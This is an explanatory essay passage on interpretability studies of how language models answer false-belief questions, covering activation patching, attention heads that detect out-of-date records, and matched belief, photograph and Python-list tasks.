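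The researchers' check on BigToM is useful because its stories do include false beliefs. They copied the last token's activation from an unrelated story into a story whose answer was almond milk. The unrelated story's answer was the first of its two possibilities. Copying the activation between layers 33 and 51 changed the answer to oat milk, the first possibility in the milk story. Copying it after layer 59 changed the answer to "thrilling plot", the unrelated story's answer. The visibility swaps followed much the same pattern as before.

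Prakash and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because BigToM's stories don't allow all the swaps they needed. They also found that the labels occupied different parts of the activations in the two sets of stories, so although the model seems to follow a similar procedure in both, it doesn't store the information in a common form. The evidence therefore supports a common procedure better than a single internal variable for belief that plays the same role across different stories, as a representation must.

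### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

A model could use order labels to keep track of almost anything, so it is unclear whether any of the mechanism behind false-belief answers is specific to minds. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* tests this with three matched tasks. In each, something records a fact, the world then changes, and the question is about the record.

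| Task | The record goes out of date | The record is up to date | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves before it moves to Juniper Lane | Alice sees it move | Where would Alice go to find it? |
| Photograph | Someone photographs the truck before it moves | Someone photographs it after it moves | Where is the truck in the photograph? |
| Code | `b = a.copy()`, then `a[1]` changes | `b = a`, then `a[1]` changes | What is `b[1]`? |

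In Python, `a.copy()` makes a separate list that keeps its old values when the original changes, while `b = a` only gives the same list a second name. The photograph task is an established control in psychology, and Deborah Zaitchik used it with preschoolers in 1990. The belief and photograph tasks each had three stories, about a truck, a change of hair colour and a misplaced library book, while the code task had one template.

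Sahin and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 1,920 attention heads. They replaced the output of one head at a time, at the last token of the prompt, using pairs in which different things changed:

| What differs | Story the output comes from | Story that receives it | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Alice is out of date | Elm to Juniper, Alice misses the move (Elm) | Juniper to Elm, Alice sees the move (Elm) | Juniper |
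| The answer | Juniper to Elm, Alice misses the move (Juniper) | Elm to Juniper, Alice misses the move (Elm) | Juniper |
| Both | Elm to Juniper, Alice sees the move (Juniper) | Elm to Juniper, Alice misses the move (Elm) | Juniper |

The brackets give each story's correct answer. In the first row, both stories have the same answer, so a head that only carries the answer should have no effect. A head that signals that Alice's belief is out of date should push the model towards Juniper Lane, the truck's old location in the receiving story. As in the test with beer and tea, that answer is correct in neither story.

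To measure the push, the researchers used a mediation score:

$$s = \big(f(p^{*})[y_{\text{pred}}] - f(p^{*})[y_{\text{orig}}]\big) - \big(f(p)[y_{\text{pred}}] - f(p)[y_{\text{orig}}]\big)$$

Here $p$ is the receiving story in a normal run, and $p^{*}$ is the same story with one head's output replaced. $f(p)[y]$ is the logit of answer $y$, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. $y_{\text{pred}}$ is the predicted answer, and $y_{\text{orig}}$ is the story's correct one. Suppose Juniper trails Elm by 6 logits before the swap and by 1 afterwards. The score is then −1 − (−6) = 5. The difference between two words' logits is their log-odds, so this swap would multiply the odds of "Juniper" against "Elm" by $e^{5}$, or about 150.

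### Separate heads for detecting and retrieving

The scores identified two largely separate groups of heads. Heads that signalled whether Alice's belief was out of date lay mainly in layers 29–35, and heads that retrieved the answer lay mainly in layers 36–46. Across all 1,920 heads, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.21. The two groups appeared in the same order in the second model, Gemma-2-27B-it.

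When both things changed at once, each head's score was close to the sum of its scores in the other two conditions. The sum correlated with the combined scores at 0.98, compared with 0.81 for the divergence scores alone and 0.72 for the answer scores alone. In Gemma, the sum correlated at 0.99. This is good evidence that the two jobs don't interfere much with each other. The high correlation is less surprising than it looks, though, because few heads do both jobs. If a head has a large score in only one of the simpler conditions, the sum will predict its combined score well as long as the head keeps doing the same job.

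The same heads mattered in all three tasks. These are the correlations between the scores, before any adjustment for negative values:

| Tasks compared | Whether the record is out of date | Which answer to retrieve |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and code | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Photograph and code | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Belief and photograph | 0.76 | 0.96 |

Similar wording does not easily explain the first column. The belief and photograph stories both feature a truck on Elm Avenue, but the pattern for beliefs is closer to the pattern for Python lists than to the one for photographs. For retrieving answers, the belief and photograph patterns are nearly identical, and a story with neither a believer nor a photograph gave a very similar pattern.

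Shared heads do not prove that two tasks share a mechanism, because a head may do different things in different tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified the components that mattered most for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five small models. The components overlapped heavily even between unrelated tasks. By one of their two methods, disabling a task's own components lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's components did. Most of the shared components were not attention heads, and the pairs about Alice isolate a much narrower difference than a whole task does, but the correlations still need support from an experiment that checks what information the heads carry.

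Sahin and colleagues steered the model using 22 of the divergence heads. For each head, they computed a direction from each of three tasks by taking the average difference in activations between out-of-date and up-to-date prompts. They then added these directions to the same heads during all three tasks, scaled to suit the task being tested. On belief questions, directions from the photograph task shifted the answer by 23.2 logits more than random directions of the same size, compared with 20.9 for directions from the belief task and 15.6 for those from the code task. Assigning the directions to the wrong heads almost eliminated the effect.

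Directions transferred less well to the other two tasks. This table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of the task's own directions:

| Questions about | Belief directions | Photograph directions | Code directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

If the three tasks used the same signal, every figure should be near 100%. The low figures suggest that the signals overlap but also contain something specific to each task. For beliefs, at least, a direction taken from text that doesn't mention anyone's mind worked as well as one taken from beliefs.

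### What the divergence heads signal

In every belief and photograph story, the out-of-date answer is the first place mentioned and the up-to-date answer is the second. A head that seems to signal "Alice is out of date" might therefore just signal "first place", much like the order labels in the drinks story. Sahin and colleagues separated these possibilities using code, where they could move a value without changing whether the list was a copy or a second name. The heads' outputs tracked that distinction far more closely than they tracked position. Swapping the outputs still worked when the correct value was in the same place in both programs.

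Another experiment with code suggests that "out of date" may not be quite the right description either. A copied list can differ from the original in one element and match it in the others. When the question was about an unchanged element, the heads' outputs still reflected that the list was a separate copy. After accounting for this, the researchers found no significant further effect of whether the requested element was out of date. The experiment isn't decisive, because position also correlated with the outputs. But if beliefs work the same way, the heads may signal something like "answer from Alice's own record" rather than "Alice is wrong".

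The researchers also examined how the signal affects retrieval. In false-belief stories, the retrieval heads gave 11.5% of their attention to the old location and 3.5% to the current one. The researchers then subtracted the average difference in activations between false-belief and true-belief stories just before those heads. This made the heads attend more to the current location, but the model changed its answer to the current location in only about 5% of these stories. When they added the difference in true-belief stories instead, the model answered with the old location in 31% of them. Redirecting attention is probably part of how the signal works, but the signal must also affect the answer in other ways.

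### What this means for recall and shortcuts

These results count against the idea that the model merely recalls false-belief stories. Remembering the Sally-Anne story wouldn't explain why the same heads respond when a program copies a list, or why a direction taken from photographs changes where the model says Alice will go. The results don't show how the model acquired the ability. It may have learned it partly from thousands of retellings of Sally-Anne and partly from code and the rest of its training data.

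They also don't rule out an abstract template. A model could follow the rule "if the record was cut off from the change, give the old value, and otherwise give the new one". Sahin and colleagues accept that their regular stories leave such strategies open. In stories with a single change, this rule always gives the same answer as genuine belief tracking, and it also fairly describes what anyone has to do to solve the task. Separating the two would require a story with more events. For example, Alice might miss the truck's move, hear about it from a friend, and then hear from someone else that it has moved back.

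### General parts or beliefs as beliefs

The finding that photographs and beliefs share a mechanism fits two opposing conclusions. One is that a system may genuinely track beliefs using general-purpose parts. To predict where Alice will go, any system has to keep the truck's old location available, detect that she missed the move, and answer from what she saw rather than from the truck's current location. None of these steps requires a mechanism used only for reasoning about minds. Similarly, a calculator can add prices even though it uses the same circuits to add weights. Harding's criteria for representation also concern whether a system uses information about a property, not whether it uses the same mechanism for anything else.

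The other conclusion is that nothing here represents a belief *as* a belief. A photograph has no desires, doesn't act, and can't be told that it is wrong. If the model has the same internal signal for Alice and for a photograph of the truck, that signal can't distinguish a believer from a photograph. It also wouldn't amount to the third of Hu and colleagues' claims, a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions.

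The first conclusion is right that being shared doesn't disqualify a mechanism. But the second identifies a gap in the evidence, since the experiments would have come out the same in a system that treated Alice as a kind of camera. A better test would use events that affect beliefs and photographs differently. If Bob phones Alice to say the truck has moved, she should go to Juniper Lane, while a photograph taken earlier will still show Elm Avenue. Researchers could look for heads that respond to the call in Alice's case but not in the photograph's, then swap those heads' outputs.

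Separate work supports the view that models track beliefs with a more general mechanism. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, gave models short passages in which an object has one colour in reality and another in a belief, a painting, the past or a hypothetical situation. They used training to find a small part of the activations that controls the colour in one context, then applied it unchanged to the others. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random part and 1 is full control, the average transfer was between 0.71 and 0.89 in three models. Belief was no more separate from hypotheticals than the other contexts were. But the models had only about 3 billion parameters, and the passages stated what someone believed, so the models didn't have to work it out from what the person had seen.

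Brain imaging has led many researchers to think that people have a subsystem specialised for reasoning about mental states, which nobody has found in these language models. As Sahin and colleagues summarise the evidence, a region called the right temporoparietal junction responds substantially more to stories about false beliefs than to stories with the same content about photographs, maps or signs. Some researchers dispute what the comparison with photographs measures.

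The two kinds of study look for different things, so the contrast is weaker than it seems. The imaging studies subtract the response to photographs from the response to beliefs, which removes whatever the two have in common. People could also have a general mechanism for out-of-date records, and this method would hide it. Sahin and colleagues looked mainly for what the tasks share. Belief and photograph scores correlated at 0.76, so some heads could still matter more for beliefs. The researchers say their results don't exclude further computation specific to beliefs.

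The brain region and the divergence heads may have different functions. According to a 2022 imaging study that Sahin and colleagues cite, activity in the region reflects what someone thinks, not whether it is true. The heads, by contrast, distinguish out-of-date from up-to-date records and carry little information about the answer. If language models have a counterpart to the brain region, it may lie outside these heads.

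### From simple stories to harder ones

The patched stories are all short and regular. Prakash and colleagues used four templates filled with different names, containers and drinks. Sahin and colleagues used three stories for beliefs, each with one change and no beliefs about beliefs. Simple stories suit patching because a researcher can attribute a changed answer to a particular difference only if the two stories otherwise match closely. Both studies also used models that already solved the task. Neither tested its swaps on stories like those from ExploreToM, which include secret watching and distracted witnesses.

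*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) began testing models on harder stories, in which every level of a nested question depends on a different event, so a single lookup can't answer "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is?" Four leading models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 73.5% on first-order questions and 20.0% on fourth-order ones when they answered directly. Twenty people who couldn't reread the stories got 6.7% of the fourth-order questions right, so the models' low scores alone are weak evidence that they lack an ability people have.

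To see where the errors came from, the researchers blocked attention to one paragraph at a time in two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. They looked at wrong answers that would have been right for a simpler question, such as where Amy thinks the cake is. In 81% of these cases for Gemma and 90% for Qwen, the most influential paragraph was the one that settles the simpler question. Blocking attention to the paragraph that settles the full question made almost no difference. The models seem to have successfully retrieved the wrong evidence, a failure that experiments restricted to correct answers can't detect. The study's patching tests did not rule out intermediate representations of nested beliefs.

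Researchers can swap activations only in models they can run themselves. Prakash, Sahin and their colleagues used models from 2024, well behind the strongest current ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Both studies also had the model answer straight away. A reasoning model may first write that Alice didn't see the truck move, then take the answer from its own text. To trace a belief in such a model, researchers would have to swap activations while it writes that sentence, and edit the sentence to see whether the answer changes to match.
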